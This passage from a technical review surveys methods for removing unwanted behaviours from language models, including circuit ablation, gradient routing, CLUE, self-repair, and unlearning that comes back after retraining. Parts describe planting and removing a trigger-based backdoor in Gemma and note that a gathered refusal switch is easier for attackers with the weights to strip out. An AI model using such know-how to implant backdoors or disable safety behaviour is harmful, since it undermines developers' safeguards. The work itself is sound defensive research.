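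Setting a unit's column in B to zero removes the unit's output without letting another unit take its place among the top k. Unlike an edge mask, this edit can go into the released weights. However, the adapter has to remain a separate part of the model, because its effect varies with the input in a way that no fixed change to the main weights can reproduce.

### Choosing the location before training

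With gradient routing, a 2024 method, developers choose in advance which part of a network will learn a behaviour, instead of searching for it later. They label the training examples that show the behaviour and let those examples update only that part. Masiak and colleagues followed a later paper on the method, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), to plant the backdoor in sparse adapters on nine layers of Gemma. The poisoned examples updated only the first few units of each adapted matrix, while ordinary examples updated all the units.

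Ablating the planted units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, even when only 63 of the 4,032 units were planted, one per matrix. The paper doesn't report how well the models followed instructions after this ablation. Their performance may have worsened, because ordinary examples had trained the planted units too. The paper does report retention after ablating circuits found by the usual search. The median was between 0.98 and 1.01 with planting and 0.98 without it, so planting made little difference to the damage.

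A developer who can label every poisoned example could delete them all. Training a model so that a behaviour is easy to remove makes more sense for a capability that only some users should have, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous biology, because one training run could then supply a model with the capability and one without it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied sparsity to the whole model, training models for small tasks from scratch. Lin and colleagues describe each neuron in these models as reading from and writing to only a few channels of the residual stream. This gives circuits clear boundaries, which should make it easier to choose what to cut. But cutting a circuit could still damage other abilities, and the method cannot help with a model that has already been trained.

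*Intrinsically interpretable attention via sparse post-training* (2025) avoids the second problem by restricting the connections between token positions in an existing model. According to Senthil Kumar, it found circuits up to 97 times smaller. Neither form of sparsity requires the developer to name a behaviour before training.

### What the developer has to know

The other methods require the developer to recognise the behaviour at some point. Condensation needs pairs of prompts that isolate the behaviour, and gradient routing needs labelled examples during training. TopKLoRA is less demanding because the adapter trains in the same way whatever the data contain, so a developer could discover the problem after training. But the developer needs to know the trigger to run the search, and Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since an attacker would keep it secret.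 The adapter also holds only what the model learned in fine-tuning, which excludes toxic language learned in pretraining.

Incomplete labels are a particular problem for gradient routing. Masiak and colleagues routed all 500 poisoned examples correctly, but an unlabelled example would have updated every unit. A few missed examples might do little harm if the planted units already produced the behaviour, because the loss on those examples would be low and the model would have little left to learn from them. But if a variant of the behaviour appeared only in unlabelled examples, the model could learn it in any unit.

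If training gathers a behaviour into one part of the model using one set of prompts, the behaviour may also survive removal on other prompts. Senthil Kumar used prompts from fixed templates and did not test whether other kinds of input would give the same circuit. This gap is serious because circuits for mathematical errors often worked much less well on reworded problems. The refusal experiment is more reassuring. Lin and colleagues trained the switch on one collection of harmful requests, and it still had a large effect on refusals in another. The backdoor experiment varied the instructions but always used the same tag and reply. None of the three studies retrained a model after removal to see whether the behaviour returned.

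Gathering can also make a safeguard easier to remove. The refusal experiment switches off a behaviour that most developers want to keep, and Lin and colleagues warn that a compact carrier is easier for attackers to target. An attacker would need access to the weights, because the switch consists of vectors rather than text, and someone with that access could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The researchers still suggest leaving the changes from safety training spread out, or not releasing models in which those changes have been gathered.

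## How much damage a removal does to other abilities

Ablating a part of a model that serves several abilities weakens all of them, so every circuit edit relies on some separation between the parts used for different behaviours. If models already used separate parts for separate behaviours, there would be no need to train them to gather a behaviour in one place. Li and Subramani measured how separate these parts are by ablating the circuit for one task and testing the model on others.

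### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, indirect object identification, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging halves of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The five models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B.

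Li and Subramani scored nodes with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply a difference in activation by a gradient. EAP-IG, a form of edge attribution patching, averages the gradient over several points. RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the model so that no credit is lost between layers. For each of 1,000 prompts, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. The circuit for a task consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of the prompts. They then set those nodes to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

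Their measure of consistency is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. A high value means that the model uses mostly the same nodes whatever the prompt. Their measure of separation is the specificity gap. For a task A, it is

(drop in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A after ablating each other task's circuit).

Suppose a model gets 90% of the prompts for task A right. Ablating A's circuit lowers this to 30%, a drop of 60 points. Ablating the circuits of the other five tasks, one at a time, lowers it by 20, 25, 15, 20 and 30 points, an average of 22. The specificity gap is then 60 − 22 = 38 points. A gap of zero can mean that ablating any of the circuits does the same serious damage or that ablating any of them does none, so the gap only makes sense alongside the drops.

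The table gives results for circuits made of components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for circuits made of single MLP neurons. Consistency is a median over models and tasks, and the other figures are averages. Necessity is again measured relative to a random set of the same size.

| Nodes | Method | Consistency (%) | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
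|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

At the level of components, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit did. The gap was larger under RelP, but almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

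The circuits had so little specificity because they overlapped. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components, whereas the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23%. The choice of method therefore affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did. The two methods' scores for the same components were also only weakly correlated (0.36). Side effects measured for a circuit found by one method are therefore little evidence about the circuit the other method finds for the same behaviour.

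In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that are contributing little at the time. Another attended to whatever mattered in the current task, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence about a gift. Many tasks need such general-purpose parts, and a search based on only one task does nothing to exclude them.

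Addition was an exception. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, this time counting only components that appeared for every prompt. On the other five tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive ones generally hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks, so some abilities seem to have components of their own, even at this coarse level.

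### How large the ablated circuits were

The component circuits were much larger than most of the circuits researchers have used for editing. The EAP-IG circuit for addition contained 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing that much of a model would ruin almost any ability, whether or not smaller parts of the model were specialised.

The circuits are also so large that they must overlap. A single-prompt circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 24 nodes, and almost all the nodes EAP-IG chose were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22.

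Large circuits also undermine the random control. The random components must come from outside the circuit, but a circuit with 24 of 26 MLP blocks leaves only two to draw from. The controls for such circuits can't have truly matched them, so the necessity scores for EAP-IG component circuits are unreliable. The specificity gap is unaffected because it doesn't use the control.

Li and Subramani report that shrinking component circuits from the top 10% of nodes to the top 5% left them unspecific, apart from some in the Gemma models. With only the top 1% (three nodes in Gemma-2-2B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B), the addition circuit was specific in most models. The results are therefore strong evidence against ablating large sets of components, but weaker evidence against editing a few. The edits for sycophancy and gender bias trained only selected attention heads, so they left unchanged the MLP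 blocks that many tasks share.

### Neurons and features

Neuron circuits were much more specific, and their size was more realistic. In Gemma-2-2B, the average EAP-IG circuit had 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the two halves of ARC.

Even so, ablating them had large side effects. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, which is a lot of damage for most repairs. The necessity scores imply that ablating random sets of the same size did little damage, so the number of neurons ablated does not by itself explain these losses. Neurons that score highly on one task probably matter to others too, even when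 they fall below the cut-off for those tasks' circuits.

The low consistency can also make a removal fail, because the model uses a different set of neurons for each prompt and only a few recur often enough to enter the task's circuit. Ablating those few damaged performance on four of the six tasks, but ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged.

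Li and Subramani also built circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits.

| Nodes in Gemma-2-2B | Average size of circuit | Consistency (%) | Specificity gap (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2,242 | 9.4 | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 226 | 17.3 | 28.3 |

Circuits made of features were as specific as circuits made of neurons but had a tenth as many nodes. Ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage with features as with neurons. The feature circuits were also more consistent, mostly because of the addition task, where consistency was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

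The feature experiment also suggests why the indirect-object circuit failed. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt. A permanent edit has to use one fixed set of nodes, so it could miss the nodes that identify the name and damage other uses of the template.

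### What these ablations leave open

Li and Subramani conclude that controlling a model through its circuits is imprecise. Their experiment supports this for circuits chosen by attribution and ablated whole, but the main editing methods differ in ways that could reduce the damage.

Ablating a whole node affects every task that uses it, even though two tasks can use the same MLP block through different edges. Editing individual edges is more precise but can still harm other abilities. In several models, edge edits aimed at social bias also damaged general language ability.

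Their searches also scored each node only by its effect on one task, without regard to other abilities, so a node that every task needs scores highly for all of them. The mask that made GPT-2 less toxic and the one that RESCUE uses for wrong answers both include a retain-set term that penalises ablating shared nodes. Li and Subramani suggest building specificity into attribution methods, and these masks already do something similar.

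The six tasks are useful abilities, whereas developers usually want to remove faults. Backdoors may have parts of their own, but toxic language and social bias are probably more like the six tasks. The tasks also required only short answers, and abilities that need long passages of text might overlap more or less than these did.

### Finding where two circuits conflict

CLUE, the unlearning method by Chen and colleagues, addresses the overlap by comparing the circuits of the forget set and the retain set. The nodes in these circuits are MLP blocks and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads. Chen and colleagues call these nodes neurons, though each is far larger than a single neuron.

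The method first trains masks with patching in both directions, which shows whether the inputs to each node act as an AND gate or an OR gate. It then assigns each node 1 if it should stay as it is or 0 if training should change it. The forget circuit's output must become 0 and the retain circuit's output must remain 1.

Consider a model with three components, A, B and C. Either A or B is enough to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the wanted behaviour needs both B and C. If F is the output of the forget circuit and R the output of the retain circuit, then

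F = A OR B, and R = B AND C.

CLUE rewrites each gate as a list of clauses that must all be true. For the first gate, these are

(A or B or not F), (not A or F), (not B or F),

and for the second they are

(not B or not C or R), (B or not R), (C or not R).

Setting F = 0 and R = 1 reduces the six clauses to four requirements: not A, not B, B, and C. No assignment can satisfy both "not B" and "B", so B is a conflict node.

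| Component | To stop the unwanted behaviour | To keep the wanted behaviour | What CLUE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | must change | not needed | trains it on the forget set |
| B | must change | must stay | trains it on both sets |
| C | not needed | must stay | freezes it |

In a real model, a program called a SAT solver searches for an assignment with as few conflicts as possible. CLUE then trains the forget nodes for one pass through the data and the conflict nodes for five.

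Another of the paper's examples shows that two circuits can overlap completely without conflicting. Suppose the unwanted behaviour needs both components A and B, while the wanted behaviour needs only one of them, and either will do. The two circuits contain the same components, so a measure of overlap would give the highest possible score. But changing A and keeping B stops the unwanted behaviour without harming the wanted one. *Navigating by Old Maps* measures conflict by counting the smallest number of clauses that can't be satisfied together, and gives the same reason for not just listing the components that two circuits share.

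Real circuits seem to contain many true conflicts. Components often add their effects together. CLUE treats such a sum as an OR gate in the forget circuit, where every contributor must change, and as an AND gate in the retain circuit, where every contributor must stay. Any component that contributes to sums in both circuits is therefore likely to be in conflict.

Chen and colleagues applied this to questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B, with one of four ordinary language tasks as the retain set. For three of the four tasks, about 4% to 5% of nodes needed changing and had no conflict, while 43% to 44% were in conflict. Interpreting pronouns was the least entangled task, with 16% of nodes needing change without conflict and 32% in conflict. CLUE's figures are therefore consistent with Li and Subramani's claim that large nodes serve many purposes at once.

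The percentages for hazardous biology were within 0.15 points of those for cybersecurity on every retain task. The two subjects have little in common, but both sets of questions are multiple-choice, so the forget circuits may have captured the process of choosing an answer as much as any hazardous knowledge.

### How well CLUE avoids the damage

The table shows results for cybersecurity, averaged over the four retain tasks. Guessing among four answers would get 75% of the forget set wrong. Preference optimisation fine-tunes the model to decline the forget questions, and CLUE uses the same objective on its selected nodes. WAGLE selects individual weights using the gradients of both losses.

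| Method | Parameters changed (%) | Wrong answers, forget set (%) | Accuracy, retain task (%) | Accuracy, other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 44.5 | 67.9 | 62.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 65.6 | 14.9 | 33.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 100 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 37.0 |
| WAGLE | 90 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 40.7 |
| CLUE | 58 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 42.9 |

CLUE removed more of the targeted behaviour than the other methods while preserving more of the model's other abilities. It also had the best averages on hazardous biology and on harmful replies to inappropriate prompts. Much of this result came from limiting which parameters the second stage of training could change. When Chen and colleagues let that stage change every parameter, accuracy on sentiment classification, the task meant to be retained, fell by 26.4 points.

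CLUE protected the one task it had a circuit for, but not most others. The last column shows that accuracy on tests outside the retain set fell from 62.4% to 42.9%. Many of these tests offer only two or four answers, so a model that guessed would score roughly a third. With sentiment classification as the retain task, the edited model scored 23.9% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

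When Chen and colleagues increased the number of retain tasks from one to ten, accuracy on the other tests rose but forgetting became weaker, because each new task put more nodes in conflict. With MMLU as the retain set, CLUE produced more forgetting than WAGLE and preserved about as much general ability. If the behaviours depend on the same nodes, a developer can't avoid this trade-off by finding better circuits.

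The comparison with fine-tuning is also less convincing than it looks. Preference optimisation lowered accuracy on the retain tasks from 67.9% to 49.7%, even though its objective included examples of those tasks. Training all parameters on a task should normally at least maintain performance on it, so this baseline was probably badly tuned. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare CLUE with training random sets of nodes of the same size, and CLUE changed more than half of the model's parameters. So the results show that training different nodes with separate objectives can help, but not how much of the benefit came from the circuits.

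The overlap doesn't seem to be fixed. After unlearning, the share of nodes in conflict fell for every retain task, including from 44% to 16% for logical expressions. Chen and colleagues think training separated the two circuits. This is plausible, since circuits do change during fine-tuning, but the drop in general accuracy shows that any separation did not extend to most other abilities.

### Why broad tests miss nearby damage

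The results for CLUE depend heavily on which abilities the researchers tested, as does every claim that an edit has few side effects. The two most common tests are poor at detecting damage to abilities close to the target behaviour.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a large sample of text, so it can hide damage to a narrow topic. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a topic and an edit raises the loss on those tokens from 3 to 6, the average loss rises by only 0.0003 and perplexity by 0.03%. Yet the model now gives the right token on that topic about a twentieth of the probability it did before. Average loss on ordinary text also hid the damage that joint fine-tuning did in the GPT-2 toxicity experiment.

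Broad benchmarks have the same weakness. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if an edit lowered accuracy by 30 points in one of them, the average over subjects would fall by about half a point, which researchers could easily mistake for noise. RESCUE's high scores on eight general benchmarks are good evidence that its repairs did no widespread damage, but weak evidence about their effect on problems that closely resemble the repaired ones. For example, a model that has learned to drop the lowest score before averaging might now do so when the question doesn't ask for it.

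Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a test for this kind of damage. They started with 584 topics from WMDP-Bio and used a search engine over Wikipedia to list up to 1,000 related articles for each. A language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, which gave about 353,000 different questions after filtering. If U is accuracy, the side effect at distance x from the target is the average of

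U(original model, c) − U(edited model, c)

over all concepts c at that distance. The result is a curve that shows how far the damage spreads, instead of a single score.

They measured these curves for eight unlearning methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found only minimal losses. On the new questions, all eight methods reduced accuracy, most of all near the target, and for nearly all, the loss shrank as the questions moved further from it. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became less related. Gradient Difference, a form of joint fine-tuning, and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, caused large losses at every distance. The curves were almost the same in three other models, so the pattern seems to depend mainly on the editing method.

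Some of this damage can be justified. Someone who removes knowledge of anthrax weapons may accept losses on closely related bacteria. Rinberg and colleagues don't claim that one shape of curve is best, and they point out that a model can sometimes rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces, which makes some loss unavoidable. But losing immunology because it appears in the same textbooks has no benefit.

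The same curves can show that an edit has removed too little. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics, so the methods had apparently suppressed particular wordings more than the knowledge behind them. Results from only the original questions and MMLU would have wrongly suggested thorough removal and almost no damage.

The distance measure sometimes ranks unrelated articles as close. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, it ranked the article on the anthrax bacterium third, but one on a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe came seventh. For Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the nearest article was about an album of the same name. Averaging over hundreds of topics reduces the effect of such errors, but a developer who uses the method for a single behaviour should check the list by hand. Rinberg and colleagues didn't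 test circuit edits such as CLUE or RESCUE, so nobody yet knows whether those produce a narrower curve.

Other tests check whether the edited model can still handle harmless prompts that share wording or style with the forgotten text. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) takes keywords from the forget set and uses a language model to write harmless questions around them. If a forgotten text explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the test might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking, or about harmless uses of either chemical. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes patterns, such as step-by-step instructions, and applies them to harmless topics. It then measures how often the edited model refuses and how good its answers are. These tests suit circuit edits because a circuit found from a narrow set of prompts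 can easily contain parts that handle the prompts' format, as the indirect-object features did.

### Near neighbours of a behaviour

For a behaviour such as toxicity or sycophancy, the most closely related abilities are often other ways of responding to similar prompts. A developer can't find these by measuring the distance between topics, and has to write tests with the behaviour in mind.

| Behaviour to remove | Nearby behaviour to keep |
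|---|---|
| Toxic replies | Quoting abuse in order to report it, or replying politely to an abusive message |
| Giving in when the user is wrong | Admitting a mistake when the user is right |
| Gender stereotypes about jobs | Using the right pronoun when the text states a person's gender |
| One recurring error in arithmetic | Similar problems where the step that looks like an error is correct |

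Tests for damage to other abilities need to compare edits that remove the unwanted behaviour equally well, and to include a control that edits randomly chosen parts outside the circuit. Researchers should check that enough parts remain outside the circuit for this control. They should also test the original model on the same questions, because the test can't detect damage on questions it already gets wrong.

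## Whether a removed behaviour comes back

A behaviour can persist after an edit if later components compensate for an ablated one, which is called self-repair. This happens in the same forward pass as the ablation, so the results of any test of the edited model on suitable prompts already reflect it. A behaviour can also return when someone trains the model further. This happens after testing, so a removal can look complete and still be easy to undo.

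### Backup heads

The first known case of self-repair was in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers lower the model's confidence in the right name. Backup name movers don't normally copy the name, but they start doing so when a researcher ablates the regular name movers.

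The negative heads also contribute to self-repair, because they suppress the correct name less once the name movers are ablated. When *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three main name movers, two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

A backup head and a negative head that eases off pose very different problems for a developer. A backup head is a second route to the behaviour, so the edit has to remove it too. A negative head that eases off provides no such route, because it only stops offsetting what was removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of an unwanted word and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, which was the head's entire net contribution.

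### How complete self-repair is

Researchers measure self-repair with two quantities. The direct effect of a component is what it adds straight to a token's logit, the score that the model later converts into a probability. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

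If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* ablated whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. When it ablated middle attention layers, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more and the late MLP blocks suppressed the answer less. The model's training did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

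Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the ablation of single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a head that favoured the right token made that token more likely. Ablating a head to suppress an offensive word could therefore make the word more likely on some prompts, even if it made the word less likely on average.

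Part of the effect needs no response from any head or MLP block. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the size of the stream. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and the division amplifies everything that remains:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the direct effect.

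If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Much of the rest came from a few neurons that had been suppressing the head's output. These neurons differed between prompts, so a developer can't simply remove a fixed list of them along with the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

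*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured a total repair of 0.97 logits. Heads and MLP blocks other than the known suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of this. Just storing the ten heads' weights less precisely also triggered repair, so complete ablation isn't necessary.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition that was already present in the intact model. On the indirect-object task, seven heads followed the pattern the paper predicts, and all seven provided this kind of opposition before ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar opposition in models with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it reversed more when the previous layer wrote more strongly. GPT-2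 was one of the two exceptions, so this correction can't explain its backup heads.

If most self-repair is reduced opposition, there are fewer hidden routes than the 70% figure suggests. The backup heads show that some do exist.

### Why testing one part at a time misses backups

A backup head does little in the intact model, so a search that ablates one head at a time is unlikely to select it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) showed this with the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It ranked 141 heads twice, first by the effect of ablating each one alone, and then by how much each head's importance grew after the three main name movers were removed. The chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head was 0.60 in the first ranking and 0.94 in the second.

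That method works because researchers already knew which heads to ablate first. Without such a starting point, they would have to test combinations, and the 11,611 edges of GPT-2 Small form about 67 million pairs and 260 billion triples.

Chen and colleagues, who studied the OR gates behind this problem, also describe ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately and ablating one removes only its share. In their example, which combines all three gates, component B₁ needs both A₁ and A₂ (AND), B₂ needs either A₃ or A₄ (OR), and C adds the signals from B₁ and B₂ (ADDER) and passes the sum to the output. The number of edges a search should return depends on its purpose.

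| Purpose | Edges from A₁ and A₂ | Edges from A₃ and A₄ | Edges from B₁ and B₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Meet Chen and colleagues' completeness criterion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Stop the behaviour | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows follow from their proofs, which treat every gate as if it fed the output directly. A cut can be smaller because the earlier gates no longer matter once C receives no input. A developer therefore needs to find every edge that crosses the cut, but not every redundant edge in the model.

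A search for parts to cut ablates all the chosen parts together, leaves the rest of the model running and checks whether the behaviour remains. The masks for toxicity in GPT-2 and for RESCUE's mathematical errors both work this way. If a backup takes over during the search, the loss on the forget set shows that the behaviour has survived, and the backup's gradient grows because the model now depends on it.

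Gradient descent can still miss a backup path. In the toy network with two sufficient paths, both gradients are zero at the start, so the search cannot begin. Signals in real models are rarely so clear-cut, and a mask can weaken many parts at once, but the search may still stop before it finds a backup that responds only to a nearly complete ablation.

Repeating the search can give some warning of interchangeable routes. Runs may disagree because they find different routes, although the disagreement can also be noise. Chen and colleagues ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds and counted how many edges differed between the resulting circuits. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, trained masks differed by about 90 more edges with the usual one-way patching than with patching in both directions. Circuits found by ACDC differed by 22 more edges with one-way patching.

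Ablating the backup components as well would make the removal more complete, but it could damage more of the model's other behaviour, because the backups have other uses. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even when the regular name movers are intact.

### Pruned concepts that return after retraining

Further training can restore a behaviour even when no backup was ready to take over. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this in small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names than to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the original task. The table shows F1 scores for all kinds of names, averaged over three runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls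 when the model misses names or labels words wrongly.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely after two passes through the retraining data. But those data were full of labelled place names, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes, so the model may have learned the task again from scratch. Pruning half the neurons didn't stop the model from regaining the ability, but the experiment doesn't show whether any of the ability had survived the pruning.

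The DistilGPT2 results are even weaker. Pruning the selected neurons did much less harm than pruning random ones, so the ranking can't have found the neurons most important to the model. It was based on the neurons' activity rather than the effect of intervening on them, and neurons that respond to place names don't necessarily cause the model to label those names.

When the ability came back in DistilBERT, the layer with the highest share of neurons linked to place names had changed from layer 6 before pruning to layer 4 after retraining. Some of the neurons linked to place names after retraining had originally responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is only a tendency. If a behaviour returns, repeating the old cut may not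 remove it, and the developer may need to search again for the neurons involved.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining can show whether information is still in a model's weights only if it doesn't teach the model that information again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore used facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama-3-8B unlearn 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If accuracy on the 157 recovers, the information must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

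They tried three kinds of fine-tuning:

- gradient difference, a form of joint fine-tuning,
- RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on prompts about the unwanted subject, and
- training on wrong answers.

They trained the models to unlearn ordinary sentences but retrained and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so the result didn't depend on one format. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

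For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when its edits lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

The recovery rate makes the edits look somewhat less effective than they were, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four answers, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model would have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79%, which is still most of the information.

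The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. RMU again failed to remove them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned information can overestimate how durable a removal is. They had only one such dataset, but the warning applies to many of the most successful circuit edits, because the backdoors and planted personal details were all added to a model later, whereas toxicity and most social bias come from pretraining.

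In another experiment, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on birthdays, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the unwanted birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining soon brought it back to 83%. The frozen layers still stored the information, so the edit could only have hidden it. This supports the argument for editing where a model looks facts up, although here the researchers knew the location because they had chosen it.

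The method suits separate facts much better than general abilities or habits. A model retrained on some insults can learn to produce others, even if it had never produced one before. For such behaviours, recovery after retraining is weak evidence that the edit failed to remove the behaviour, unless the edited model is compared with one that never had it.

### Two models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

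Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its Korean. They compared it with an oracle, a model of the same design trained only on English. In a parallel experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical predictions on both languages. Judged by its output, the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean perfectly. They then trained both models on Korean for the same 500 steps, and the bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights, learned to imitate the oracle equally well but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

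The two imitators behaved alike before the retraining, so no test of their output could have predicted the difference, which came from what remained in the weights. A developer who compares a circuit edit with fine-tuning only by how often the behaviour appears will miss any such difference.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the predictions of another, called the teacher. The new model learns only from the teacher's output, so it is unlikely to acquire an ability that the teacher has but that doesn't appear in that output. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a new one. The new model relearned the removed abilities much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Distillation worked less well after RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had lost much of the ability it was supposed to keep.

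Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

new starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise.

An α of 0 does no damage, and larger values erase more of the old weights. More damage made the removal more durable, but the model needed more training to recover its useful abilities. At the strongest settings, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

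The evidence from a full-sized pretrained model is less favourable. In Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods balanced durability and retained ability similarly well. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original training data.

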